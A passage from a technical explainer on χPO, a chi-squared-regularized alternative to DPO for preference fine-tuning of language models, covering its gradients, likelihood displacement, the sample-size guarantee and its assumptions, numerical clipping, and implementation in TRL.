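The gradient shows how the new link function affects training. When the log-probability of a response rises by a small amount, its implicit reward rises by β times that amount under DPO. Under χPO the factor is β(1 + z), because z grows in proportion to itself. Inside the clip, with m for the margin, the gradient of the χPO loss is

−σ(−m) · β · [ (1 + z⁺) ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − (1 + z⁻) ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ]

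DPO's gradient is the same without the two factors in parentheses. At the start of training, both factors are 2, so χPO initially behaves like DPO with twice the β.

A stronger penalty restrains the policy even though it makes the gradient larger. The larger factor also makes the margin m grow faster as the policy moves, so the policy reaches a given margin after a smaller change in probability. As the margin grows, σ(−m) shrinks and the pair has less influence on training.

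A margin of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73% preference for the chosen response. With β = 0.1 and the rejected response held at a ratio of 1, DPO reaches this margin when log z⁺ = 10, a ratio of about 22,000. χPO reaches it when z⁺ + log z⁺ = 11, a ratio of about 8.8. For a 100-token response, each token's probability increases by an average of 10.5% under DPO and 2.2% under χPO.

If the chosen response's ratio stays at 1 and only the rejected response's ratio falls, DPO needs a rejected ratio of about 0.00005 and χPO needs about 0.00012. These are nearly the same because z is almost zero in both cases, so χPO has little more than DPO's logarithm left. The table also includes DPO at β = 0.2, which matches χPO's gradient at the start of training.

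| Ratio needed for a margin of 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | χPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response, with rejected at 1 | 22,000 | 8.8 | 148 |
| Rejected response, with chosen at 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00012 | 0.0067 |

So the extra term restrains increases in the probability ratio far more than decreases. Doubling DPO's β cannot reproduce this pattern because it restrains both equally on a logarithmic scale. Compared with DPO at β = 0.2, χPO allows a much smaller increase in the chosen response's probability but a much larger decrease in the rejected one's. The difference from DPO grows if training continues. For a margin of 2 at β = 0.1, the chosen ratio must reach about 18 under χPO and 485 million under DPO.

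This asymmetry suits a penalty against overoptimization, because lowering a response's probability is in itself less risky than raising it. However, the probability removed from one response must be added to others.

### When chosen responses lose probability too

DPO tends to lower the likelihood of chosen and rejected responses together, which researchers call likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a fine-tuned model before and after DPO and found that the average log-likelihood of both kinds of response fell on the test set. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that when both fall, probability shifts to responses outside the dataset, and confirms this shift in an experiment. Displacement can therefore lead to overoptimization.

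The gradient alone doesn't explain the effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's likelihood when the response wins comparisons more often than the current model predicts. If a model could adjust each response separately, training on a single pair would raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. But a neural network uses the same weights for every response, so a step that makes one response less likely can do the same to a similar one. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the fall in their example to a restricted set of reward functions, which leads the learner to extrapolate wrongly to responses outside the data.

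Huang and colleagues claim in Remark 4.1 that χPO can mitigate the problem. Their evidence is the four-response example, in the case where the learner picks the wrong reward. If β is below 1/(2 log n), or 0.22 for n = 10, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset. They state that for the same values of β, χPO raises the probability of the safe response above its reference value.

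The second half of the claim is too broad, because χPO prevents the safe response from losing probability over a wide range of β, but not at every value where this happens under DPO. As β approaches zero, the χPO policy also puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward, which here is the bad one. As β decreases, the safe response returns to its reference probability at approximately β = 1/(2(n − 1 + log n)), which is about 0.044 for n = 10, and then falls below it. At β = 0.03, the safe response has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.30, while the bad one has risen to about 0.70. The range where χPO prevents the loss includes β = 1/√n, which is of the order that Huang and colleagues recommend for this example.

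The χPO loss alone does not prevent both responses from becoming less probable. Let z be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and suppose z falls to 0.01 for the chosen response. With β = 0.1, χPO still reaches a margin of 1 if z falls to about 0.00000046 for the rejected response, and DPO needs about 0.00000045. The χPO loss is then the same as when z rises to 8.8 for the chosen response and stays at 1 for the rejected one. When z is this small for both responses, the gradient factor 1 + z is almost 1, so χPO offers no more protection than DPO. Long responses easily reach such small ratios. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% less probable, z for the whole response falls to about 0.006.

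χPO does have one advantage near the start. When the chosen response has a higher ratio than the rejected one, raising its log-probability widens the margin more than lowering the rejected response's log-probability by the same amount. If the chosen ratio is 3 and the rejected ratio is 0.5, the two factors are 4β and 1.5β. DPO weights the two moves equally throughout. This may help a pair that begins to separate in the right way, but it can't rescue one whose chosen response has already collapsed.

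Pipano and colleagues proposed a general test for displacement based on where f has its minimum. They proved that the same pairwise loss follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the probability of every response in the dataset falls to at most c times its reference value, where c is the location of the minimum. Since c is about 0.37 for KL and about 0.57 for the mixed penalty, they expect χPO to reduce displacement relative to DPO but not eliminate it.

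Those two numbers depend on an arbitrary choice. Adding a multiple of (z − 1) to f leaves the full divergence unchanged, because z − 1 averages to zero under π_ref. It also leaves the loss unchanged, because it shifts the link function by a constant. But it moves the minimum. Subtracting (z − 1) once puts the minimum at 1 for both KL and the mixed penalty, so the test can't rank the two losses. The first result, that fitting the pairs does not by itself control what happens to the other responses, is more robust.

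Pipano and colleagues' SquaredPO loss is still a useful comparison because, unlike χPO, it restrains decreases in a response's probability. For a margin of 1 at β = 0.1, with the chosen response's ratio at 1, SquaredPO requires lowering the rejected response's ratio only to about 0.17. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a smaller model and a different dataset, the figures were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

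Chosen responses in the Llama experiment still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for avoiding displacement. They tracked these probabilities for DPO and SquaredPO but not for χPO, so the experiment doesn't show how often chosen responses lose probability under χPO in practice.

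## What the sample-size guarantee promises and assumes

The mixed penalty limits how far the ideal policy can move from π_ref, but a real policy is learned from a finite set of comparisons and is affected by the errors in them. Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues bounds how much true reward the policy can lose because of those errors. The theorem is the formal basis for describing χPO as robust to overoptimization, so that description depends on the theorem's assumptions and constants.

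### Three sources of error

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy, n for the number of comparisons and |Π| for the number of policies in the class Π that training searches. Let δ be the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, and let L = log(|Π|/δ). True rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and V_max limits the gap between any two implicit rewards for the same prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π̂ satisfies the following for every comparator policy π* at once:

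J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max e^(2R_max) √( C(π*) L / n ) + β C(π*) + V_max² e^(4R_max) L / (β n)

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The first term is estimation error, which comes from judging the comparator with an imperfect reward and doesn't depend on β. The second is bias, which arises because a strong penalty keeps the policy from moving toward comparators that are better than π_ref. A huge β leaves the policy at π_ref. The third is overoptimization error, which comes from relying too heavily on the fitted reward and grows as β shrinks. A tiny β gives almost all the probability to whichever response has the highest fitted reward.

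Choosing β in proportion to V_max e^(2R_max) √( L / (n C(π*)) ) brings all three terms to the same order:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max e^(2R_max) √( C(π*) L / n )

Coming within Δ of the comparator therefore takes a number of comparisons proportional to C(π*) L / Δ². Halving Δ takes four times as many comparisons, and a comparator with twice the coverage coefficient takes twice as many. This is a single-policy guarantee because the number doesn't depend on the coverage of π̂.

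### Why the trained policy's coverage drops out

The proof begins with the accuracy of the implicit reward, r̂ = βφ(z). Minimizing the χPO loss is maximum likelihood estimation over all the implicit rewards that the policy class can express. If one of these rewards produces the true preference probabilities, then by a standard result the fitted probabilities differ from the true ones by at most 2L/n in average squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions.

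Turning preference probabilities back into reward gaps is expensive. A gap of 5 gives a 99.3% preference and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. This is the source of the exponential factor in R_max, which Huang and colleagues describe as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the clipped reward gap between two responses from π_ref. Then

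ε² ≤ 128 R_max² e^(4R_max) L / n

The next step connects this reward to the penalty. A policy is optimal for a reward r under the mixed penalty if r = βφ(z) + λ for every response. The implicit reward of π̂ satisfies this condition with λ = 0, by definition. The objective is concave, so the condition is sufficient, and π̂ maximizes

E_π[r̂] − P(π), where P(π) = β χ²(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Any policy that gives every response a positive probability is optimal in this sense for its own implicit reward, even before training. The pessimism comes from the link function, and training only has to make the implicit reward accurate.

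Because π̂ does at least as well as π* on this objective,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ( E_π*[r − r̂] + P(π*) ) + ( E_π̂[r̂ − r] − P(π̂) )

Adding and subtracting the average error under π_ref turns both reward errors into errors in reward gaps. The change-of-measure inequality then bounds them by kε√C(π*) and kε√C(π̂), where k = 2V_max/R_max.

The factor k comes from clipping, because the optimality argument uses the unclipped reward while maximum likelihood bounds the error only in the clipped one. When the clip is active, the fitted gap is at least 2R_max and the true gap is at most R_max, so the error is at least R_max. This can happen for at most a fraction ε²/R_max² of pairs from π_ref, and clipping changes the gap in each such pair by at most V_max.

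The penalties complete the argument. KL is at most twice the chi-squared divergence, so P(π*) is at most 3β(C(π*) − 1)/2. P(π̂) is at least β(C(π̂) − 1)/2. Substituting both gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ kε√C(π*) + (3/2)β C(π*) + [ kε√C(π̂) − ½β C(π̂) ]

The bracket contains everything that depends on the trained policy's coverage. Its positive part grows with the square root of C(π̂) and its negative part grows with C(π̂) itself, so the bracket is at most k²ε²/(2β), which is the overoptimization term. DPO would instead subtract β times the KL divergence. Since C can be exponentially larger than KL, this subtraction could no longer keep the bracket small.

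The published proof has a small error in the step that bounds P(π*). It uses KL ≤ χ², which is false when χ² is defined with a factor of one half. For example, a policy that always gives a response of reference probability 1/2 has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.5. Correcting the error raises the coefficient of the bias term from 1 to 3/2 and leaves the rate unchanged.

### What the model and the data must satisfy

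The policy class must contain the exact optimum of the mixed objective for the true reward. Huang and colleagues note that this is equivalent to requiring the implicit rewards to include the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The requirement is standard in reinforcement learning theory, but it is strong for a language model because some setting of the weights must give every possible complete response the right probability. The theorem has no error term for a class that only approximates the optimum. Changing β also changes which policy the class must contain.

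The theorem applies to the policy that minimizes the χPO loss over the whole policy class. Developers run gradient descent for a limited number of steps and may stop early, and the bound has no term for the difference between the policy they get and the exact minimizer. Stopping early could make the model better or worse than that minimizer.

The guarantee also assumes that the comparisons are independent, that both responses in each comparison are drawn from π_ref, and that the prompts are like those on which the model will be judged. If another model, μ, generated the responses, the fitted reward is accurate on μ's responses, while the penalty still measures distance from π_ref. The proof still works with ε² multiplied by M if μ gives every response at least 1/M of its probability under π_ref. But M can be large because it applies to whole responses. If μ makes each token of a 100-token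 response 5% less likely than π_ref does, M is at least about 170. Fine-tuning a substitute reference model on the preferred responses may reduce this mismatch, but it doesn't make the assumption true.

Finally, preferences must follow Bradley-Terry with rewards in a known range. Huang and colleagues prove that without such a reward, no algorithm can have a general single-policy guarantee. Widening the range from R_max = 1 to R_max = 3 raises the strongest possible preference from 73% to 95%, but multiplies V_max e^(2R_max) by 164 if V_max = 2R_max.

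### Does bounding V_max assume the answer?

Huang and colleagues raise an objection to their own bound on implicit rewards. Just as R_max limits the optimal policy's density ratios, V_max keeps every ratio in the class at or below 1 + V_max/β, which also bounds every policy's coverage coefficient. The theorem therefore seems to assume that the data cover all policies, an assumption it was meant to avoid.

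They reply that chi-squared regularization makes the restriction harmless. The target policy, which the class must contain, already satisfies the bound with V_max = 2R_max, so a learner could discard every policy that violates the bound and still keep the target. With DPO, discarding policies this way may remove the target, because its density ratios can be of order exp(R_max/β). Raising β would reduce those ratios but increase bias.

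Putting the bound for all policies, C(π̂) ≤ 1 + V_max/β, directly into the error would give a weaker theorem. It leaves a term of order ε/√β to balance against a bias of order β. The best choice is β of order ε^(2/3), and the total error then shrinks only as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) in Theorem 3.1. The subtraction in the proof therefore improves the rate even when every ratio is bounded.

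If a set of reward functions with values between 0 and R_max includes the true one, converting each function into its optimal policy under the mixed penalty produces a policy class that meets both requirements. But nobody trains a language model over such a class. An ordinary network can give a response 22,000 times its reference probability, which with β = 0.05 means an implicit reward of about 1,100. V_max is then at least that large, and the tuned bound is proportional to V_max.

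The clip in the loss doesn't solve this problem, because it limits the margin only on pairs in the dataset and the network can still give extreme ratios to other responses. Huang and colleagues say that developers can measure V_max and control it, for example by clipping. But they caution in their appendix that clipping the implicit rewards could remove the optimal policy from the class, because those rewards include an unknown constant for each prompt. Limiting only the gaps between rewards avoids this difficulty but requires checking every pair of responses.

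Measuring the range of implicit rewards after training is more practical, because for a fixed β the proof uses only π̂'s own range, not the range across the whole class. A developer could estimate π̂'s range by computing density ratios for many sampled responses. This would give only a lower bound, since the sample may miss the most extreme response, but a very large value would still show that the theorem gives no useful assurance about that model.

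### The best β depends on the comparator

The tuned rate requires β to be proportional to 1/√C(π*), so a developer has to know how well the data cover the comparator policy π*. The developer can in principle compute C for a particular policy, but choosing the right comparator depends on the candid

policies' true rewards, which the developer doesn't know.

One option is to set β without C, in proportion to V_max e^(2R_max) √(L/n). The guarantee still holds for all comparators at once, but the error bound becomes proportional to C(π*) instead of its square root. For C = 100, the bound is about ten times as large, and a given accuracy requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. For comparators close to π_ref, the two choices of β give nearly the same bound.

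Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a class built from bounded rewards, a single value of β achieves the better rate against every comparator. This is because one comparator offers the best combination of reward and coverage, and a β chosen for that comparator also works for the others. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to find this value from data, because it depends on every policy's coverage and true reward.

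The constants in the proof give some idea of how much a wrong choice of β loosens the error bound. Let m be the chosen β divided by the value the proof uses. The bound is then proportional to 2 + 3m + 1/m, where the three terms represent estimation error, bias and overoptimization, respectively. This expression equals 6 at m = 1, about 32 when β is ten times too large, and about 12 when β is ten times too small. The bound only limits the error, so a real model's error could respond quite differently to the same changes in β.

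### Putting numbers into the bound

The appendix to Huang and colleagues contains a version with explicit constants, Theorem F.1. After tuning β, it gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (64 + 4γ) V_max e^(2R_max) √( C(π*) L / n )

where γ is the weight on the KL part of the penalty, 1 in standard χPO. The corrected bound on KL gives a constant of 67.9 at γ = 1, so the printed value of 68 survives. (The untuned inequality in the same theorem has a 32 in its first term where the proof gives 16.)

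Huang and colleagues don't work out a numerical case, but the constants make it easy to do. Take R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C = 2 and L = 20, with n = 92,900, the size of the training set in their own experiment. The square root is about 0.021, and the bound comes to

68 × 2 × 7.39 × 0.021 ≈ 21

The true reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, and a bound of 21 rules nothing out. The bound would drop below 1 at about 40 million comparisons and below 0.1 at about 4 billion.

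For these values, the theorem guarantees only that the reward estimate's root-mean-square error in reward gaps is below 1.23, while the true gaps never exceed 1. The corresponding β is about 3.5. With that much regularization, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability to at most 1.29 times its reference value, so it would barely differ from the reference policy.

The bound is this large partly because the proof is loose. To convert preference probabilities into reward gaps, the proof uses a general inequality with a factor of 4e²V_max, which is 59 here. Calculating the worst case directly, for true gaps up to 1 and clipped gaps up to 2, gives a factor of 6.7 instead. That would reduce the final bound to about 2.4, which is still more than the whole reward scale.

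L = 20 is also optimistic, because with δ = 0.05 it allows for only about 24 million different policies. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, which would make L about 11 billion. Huang and colleagues note that standard methods extend the theorem to infinite policy classes by counting policies that behave almost alike as one. This could make the effective L far smaller than 11 billion, but nobody knows its value for a language model.

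So the theorem can't certify a particular training run, and a developer should not use it to calculate β or the size of a dataset. It does show that the error scales with the square root of the comparator's coverage and the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, and that it doesn't depend on the trained policy's coverage.

### Which comparators are well covered

The coverage coefficient, C, is the quantity in the bound that varies most between comparators. For a policy that always gives the same response, C is 1 divided by that response's probability under π_ref, which is usually tiny. If π_ref gives each of a response's 100 tokens a probability of 1/e, or about 0.37, the response has a probability of e^(−100), and C is e^100, or about 3 × 10⁴³. A bound proportional to √C is useless for this comparator at any feasible dataset size, even if the response is excellent and ordinary.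 Huang and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it shows a limit of their guarantee for text.

Useful comparators spread their probability over many plausible responses. A policy that samples only from the best tenth of π_ref's responses has C = 10, however long those responses are. Another policy draws 16 responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest true reward. Its coverage coefficient is at most 16²/31, or about 8.3, so its bound is only about twice as large as for C = 2. The theorem therefore supports the modest expectation that, with enough data, χPO should compete with careful selection among the responses that π_ref already produces.

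C is also an average over prompts, so a single badly covered prompt can make it very large. Since the guarantee holds for every comparator, we can switch to one that follows π_ref on that prompt and is otherwise unchanged. If the prompt has probability 1/1000, this lowers the comparator's average reward by at most R_max/1000 and removes the prompt's excess contribution to C.

Huang and colleagues show that the theorem carries over unchanged when the model is described as making a sequence of decisions about tokens. The density ratio is still taken over the whole response, so coverage is no easier to achieve. If a comparator has an average density ratio of 1.2 at each token, regardless of the earlier tokens, then over 100 tokens C is 1.2^100, or about 83 million.

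These figures may be too pessimistic, because C treats responses as unrelated, whereas a reward model can learn about a new response from similar ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for some earlier methods use tighter measures that account for this, and that their own technique appears unable to use those measures.

### When the penalty is part of the goal

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, measure success differently from Theorem 3.1. They prove that a KL-regularized method can have a single-policy guarantee with a faster rate than χPO's, and that chi-squared regularization needs no coverage condition. These results therefore do not contradict the claim that KL is too weak, though they may seem to.

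Theorem 3.1 compares policies by true reward alone, while Zhao and colleagues compare them by true reward minus the penalty. Their goal is to come within Δ of the best possible value of this regularized objective, which favors policies close to π_ref. With a large enough β, π_ref itself is nearly optimal by this measure, so a learner can succeed with almost no data.

The main setting uses noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, though the results extend to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. For KL regularization, the algorithm fits a reward by least squares, subtracts an explicit uncertainty penalty from each response's reward, and then computes the usual exponential policy. The required number of samples is proportional to D²/(βΔ), up to logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward class. D² measures how much two reward functions that agree on the data could still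 disagree on the responses of the optimal regularized policy. Earlier analyses of the same objective either needed all-policy concentrability or had a rate of 1/Δ².

For linear rewards, D² depends on a response's features and not directly on its probability. The response-level measure, averaged over π_ref's own responses, equals the number of features. A response with ordinary features can therefore be well covered by this measure even if its exact wording has probability e^(−100).

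Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for KL regularization. On some problems, every algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to the largest density ratio of the optimal regularized policy times the smaller of 1/(βΔ) and 1/Δ². For rewards between 0 and 1, that ratio can be as large as exp(1/β). The lower bound uses density ratios and the upper bound uses D², so they don't match exactly.

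The algorithm is simpler when the penalty's function f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. It fits the reward by least squares and optimizes the regularized objective, with no allowance for uncertainty. The number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/(βΔ), again up to logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward class, and doesn't depend on coverage. A matching lower bound shows that this rate can't be improved in general. Chi-squared divergence, whose curvature is always 1, and the mixed penalty, whose curvature is 1 + 1/z, are both strongly convex. KL isn't, because its curvature, 1/z, approaches zero as z grows.

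The regularizer's curvature controls how strongly the policy responds to an error in the reward. A small change in one response's fitted reward changes that response's probability by at most about π_ref/(β f″(z)) per unit of reward. Under KL, this bound equals π/β, so errors have the greatest effect on responses that the policy makes likely, and those responses may be rare in the data. Under chi-squared, the bound is π_ref/β, and the loss in the regularized objective is then at most of order ε²/β, where ε measures the reward error on responses drawn from π_ref.

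Simulations by Zhao and colleagues were consistent with this. With two possible actions, the shortfall in the regularized objective, averaged over 100 trials, fell roughly as 1/n under both penalties. Poorer coverage increased the shortfall under KL but not under chi-squared. In a test with images of handwritten digits, they compared a uniform reference policy with one that gave half its probability to a fixed action and spread the rest evenly. The difference between the results for the two policies disappeared much sooner under chi-squared than under KL. These are small decision problems, very different from text generation, and the results measure only the regularized objective.

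Converting the result back to true reward brings back the dependence on coverage and the slower 1/Δ² rate. For any comparator π*, the shortfall in true reward is at most the shortfall in the regularized objective plus the comparator's own penalty, P(π*). Under pure chi-squared regularization, the first term is of order ε²/β and the second is β(C(π*) − 1)/2. These are the overoptimization and bias terms of Theorem 3.1. Competing with π* to within Δ requires β of order Δ/C(π*), so the sample requirement of 1/(βΔ) becomes C(π*)/Δ².

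The KL result doesn't give DPO a guarantee either, because the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues gets its pessimism from the explicit allowance for uncertainty, which DPO lacks. They say this allowance needs heuristic approximations for neural networks. The algorithm's sample requirement also depends on how well the data cover the optimal regularized policy, whereas Theorem 3.1 allows any comparator. In the four-response example, weakening the KL penalty moves the optimal regularized policy toward the rare good response, whose density ratio approaches 2n, so a dataset of n comparisons can't be expected to cover it. The safe response has a coverage coefficient of only 2, and χPO's guarantee applies to it directly.

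*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of regularized objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the online setting, where the model keeps producing responses and receiving new labels. Its theory covers KL and the mixed penalty but excludes pure chi-squared, for the same reason that χPO needs the KL term. The first algorithm uses optimism, the reverse of pessimism, by adding a bonus to the reward of uncertain responses so that the model will try them. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows as log T. A second algorithm avoids calculating the bonus, which can take a lot of computation, and its shortfall falls as 1/T.

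The first bound of Wu and colleagues contains a constant that depends on the penalty. Applying their formula gives 1 for KL and the largest value of 1/(1 + z) for the mixed penalty in its halved form. That value is close to 1 whenever the ratio z is very small for some response, so the bound gives the mixed penalty little advantage over KL. An online learner can try an unfamiliar response because new labels can correct the reward model if it overrates that response. χPO works offline and gets no new labels, so optimism would push the policy toward the responses on which the reward model is least reliable.

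## Choosing the parameters and catching numerical failures

Developers can't calculate β for a language model from the theorem, so they have to find a value by experiment. χPO also has a numerical problem that DPO avoids, because it takes the exponential of a sum over every token in a response. Huang and colleagues report that the resulting ratios sometimes made training unstable, and that a modified link function was more stable and performed better.

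### The link function used in the experiments

The modified link function is

φ̃(z) = exp( clip[ α log z ] ) + γ log z

where the clip keeps α log z between −88 and 20. Within that range the function equals z^α + γ log z, and setting α and γ to 1 gives the standard χPO link. Huang and colleagues searched over α = 1/4 and 1 and γ = 0.1 and 1 for a fixed β. They don't publish the full results of this search or compare runs with and without the clip, so the claim about stability rests on their word.

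The modified link changes χPO's gradient factor from β(1 + z) to β(αz^α + γ). At the start of training, the factor is β(α + γ), compared with β for DPO. The table compares the settings at β = 0.05. Its last two columns give the ratio a chosen response needs for a margin of 1 if the rejected response's ratio stays at 1.

| Link | Factor at the start, relative to DPO | Chosen ratio z | log z |
|---|---|---|---|
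| DPO | 1 | 485 million | 20 |
| α = 1/4, γ = 0.1 | 0.35 | 153,000 | 11.9 |
| α = 1/4, γ = 1 | 1.25 | 16,000 | 9.7 |
| α = 1, γ = 0.1 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
| α = 1, γ = 1 | 2 | 18.1 | 2.9 |

If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same ratios are also the highest that the optimal policy can give any response.

The exponent α has by far the larger effect on this ceiling. At α = 1, the first term of the link gives chi-squared divergence. Smaller values give a milder divergence, between KL and chi-squared, whose penalty depends on the average of z^α over the model's responses. Huang and colleagues describe α = 1/4 as easier to optimize, probably because the gradient factor grows more slowly with the log ratio. With γ = 1, raising a response's log ratio from 0 to 10 multiplies the factor by about 11,000 at α = 1, but only by about 3 at α = 1/4.

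The milder divergence needs more data to give the same guarantee. Huang and colleagues expect it to have a single-policy guarantee with a slightly slower rate, but they don't write out the proof. A simple version of the argument, which replaces Cauchy-Schwarz with Hölder's inequality and assumes bounded reward errors, suggests a larger difference. After tuning, it gives an error bound of order n^(−α/(1+α)), which is n^(−1/2) at α = 1 and n^(−1/5) at α = 1/4. Halving the bound would therefore take four times as many comparisons at α = 1 and 32 times as many at α = 1/4. A sharper proof might give a faster rate.

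The weight γ has little effect on the theorem's bound. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 changes the constant in the tuned bound from 68 to 64.4. Huang and colleagues caution that γ may matter more in practice, because it also affects the range of implicit rewards and which policy the model must be able to represent. Its main effect is on responses that lose probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can lower a response's ratio to about exp(−1/(βγ)). At β = 0.05, this limit is e^(−20) for γ = 1 and e^(−200) for γ = 0.1. A small γ therefore lets the model nearly eliminate disfavoured responses. It also weakens the gradient on any response whose ratio is already near zero, because the factor falls to about βγ once z^α is close to zero.

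The published settings appear to use α in two ways. The search used α = 1/4 and 1, but the table of final settings lists α as 1.25 and 2.00, which are probably values of 1 + α, the order of the divergence. Entering 1.25 directly as α in the link function would give a steeper penalty than chi-squared. At z = 18, the first term would be 37, compared with 18 for chi-squared.

### How long responses inflate the ratio

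Suppose training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.1 nats (natural-log units). Each token becomes only about 10.5% more probable, but the response's log ratio is 20, so z is about 485 million. With β = 0.05 and R_max = 1, the theoretical ceiling on z is 1 + R_max/β = 21, a log ratio of about 3. To stay under it, the 200 tokens can gain only about 0.015 nats each on average.

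DPO tolerates such values. At β = 0.05, a log ratio of 20 contributes only 1 to the margin. A user in the online forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation* reported DPO rewards of +15 for chosen responses and −35 for rejected ones. If the user had kept the default β of 0.1 in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the log ratios would be 150 and −350. One run is weak evidence of what is typical, but DPO can train with these numbers, whereas χPO exponentiates the log ratio, and e^150 is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic.

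Rounding errors also matter more under χPO than under DPO. Many training runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about eight significant binary digits. It rounds a summed log-probability near −400 to a multiple of 2, so the error can be as large as 1. Under DPO with β = 0.05, an error of 1 in the log ratio changes the implicit reward by 0.05. Under χPO, the same error can multiply z by 2.7, and at z = 18 this raises the implicit reward by about 1.6, more than the range of true rewards. The code should therefore sum the log-probabilities in 32-bit precision, even if the model runs in 16-bit.

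### The inner and outer clips

The inner clip in the modified link applies to each response separately. When α log z exceeds 20, the exponential stays constant and contributes no gradient. The γ log z term remains, so the response still gets a DPO-style gradient with strength βγ.

This clip mainly prevents numerical failure. At β = 0.05 it allows implicit rewards of up to 24 million, which is too high to limit the policy in practice. In 32-bit arithmetic the exponential overflows to infinity when its input passes about 88.7. In float16, another 16-bit format, it overflows at about 11.1, so a cap of 20 is too high there. Huang and colleagues justify the cap by citing the ceiling on the optimal policy's ratios. The cap is far above that ceiling for any ordinary β, so it doesn't exclude the policy training is meant to find.

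They also report that the exponential tends to underflow when the log ratio is very negative. Underflow should be less harmful than overflow because it replaces a tiny number with zero, but it causes trouble if the code then computes log z by taking the logarithm of that zero. Using the summed log ratio directly in the γ log z term avoids this.

Lowering the inner cap from 20 to about 3, to match the theoretical ceiling, would weaken the regularization. Above the cap the implicit reward grows only as βγ log z, so the policy would face a KL penalty on the large ratios that chi-squared is supposed to restrain.

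The outer clip, from the original χPO loss, acts on the margin between two responses. Once the margin passes 2R_max in either direction, the loss is constant and the pair contributes no gradient. This is useful when the chosen response is ahead, because the margin is already larger than any true reward gap could be. But when the rejected response is that far ahead, the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and the clip removes the gradient that would correct it. With R_max = 1, the loss on such a pair stays at 2.13.

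A pair can reach that state easily. At β = 0.05 and α = γ = 1, with the chosen response at a ratio of 1, the rejected response only needs a ratio of about 37, which over 200 tokens is an average gain of 0.018 nats per token. These flat regions don't affect the proof, but gradient descent can get stuck in them unless updates from other pairs move the model back.

Removing the outer clip causes a different problem, exploding gradients, which come mainly from rejected responses that have gained probability. If a rejected response has a log ratio of 10, its gradient factor is about 1,100, compared with 0.1 at the start of training. A chosen response with the same log ratio is harmless, because the margin is then so large that the loss is almost flat.

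Both clips are necessary. With only the inner clip, the margin can still reach millions. The outer clip alone can't prevent overflow because the code applies it after computing the exponentials. If both exponentials are infinite, subtracting them gives NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the model's weights. Even if only one is infinite, backpropagation multiplies the outer clip's zero gradient by infinity, which also gives NaN.

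Huang and colleagues include the outer clip in their algorithm, but they acknowledge not knowing the value of R_max and don't list one in their experimental settings, so it is unclear whether their runs used the clip. A developer who uses it can start with a generous value such as R_max = 3, which puts the clip at a margin of 6, where far fewer pairs should get stuck.

### Library support

Huang and colleagues built χPO on the DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for preference training. As of August 2026, the documentation for TRL's stable version, 1.10.0, listed four divergences for this trainer: reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and an α-divergence. The documentation listed no option for chi-squared or the mixed penalty, so χPO needs custom code.

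None of the alternatives to reverse KL is a milder version of χPO. *Beyond Reverse KL*, on which TRL bases this option, gives the α-divergence link as (1 − z^(−a))/a, where a is TRL's α setting. At the default a = 0.5, the link stays below 2 however large z becomes. The links for forward KL and Jensen-Shannon also level off. All three therefore restrain large increases in probability less than reverse KL does, whereas χPO restrains them more. Setting a = −1 would give z − 1, the link for pure chi-squared, which lacks the log term that χPO needs.

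The equivalent in PyTorch's torchtune library, *DPOLoss*, takes only β and a label-smoothing setting. The same parameter name can also mean different things in different libraries. In the PyTorch loss for RSO, a relative of DPO, `gamma` serves the same purpose as DPO's β. In the PPO settings of Swift, another training framework, `gamma` is the discount factor for later rewards.

The custom code is short:

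```
# u_pos, u_neg: log ratios summed over the response, in 32-bit
def link(u):
    return exp(clip(alpha * u, -88, 20)) + gamma * u

margin = beta * (link(u_pos) - link(u_neg))
margin = clip(margin, -2 * R_max, 2 * R_max)   # outer clip
loss   = -log_sigmoid(margin)
```

Some of TRL's other options would change the method. `sigmoid_norm` averages log-probabilities over tokens, and `ld_alpha` can give less weight to the later tokens of the longer response. `sync_ref_model` periodically moves the reference model toward the trained one, which resets the ratios, so they no longer measure how far the model has drifted from the policy that generated the data. `ld_alpha` and `sync_ref_model` are off by default and should stay off.

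### An order of work

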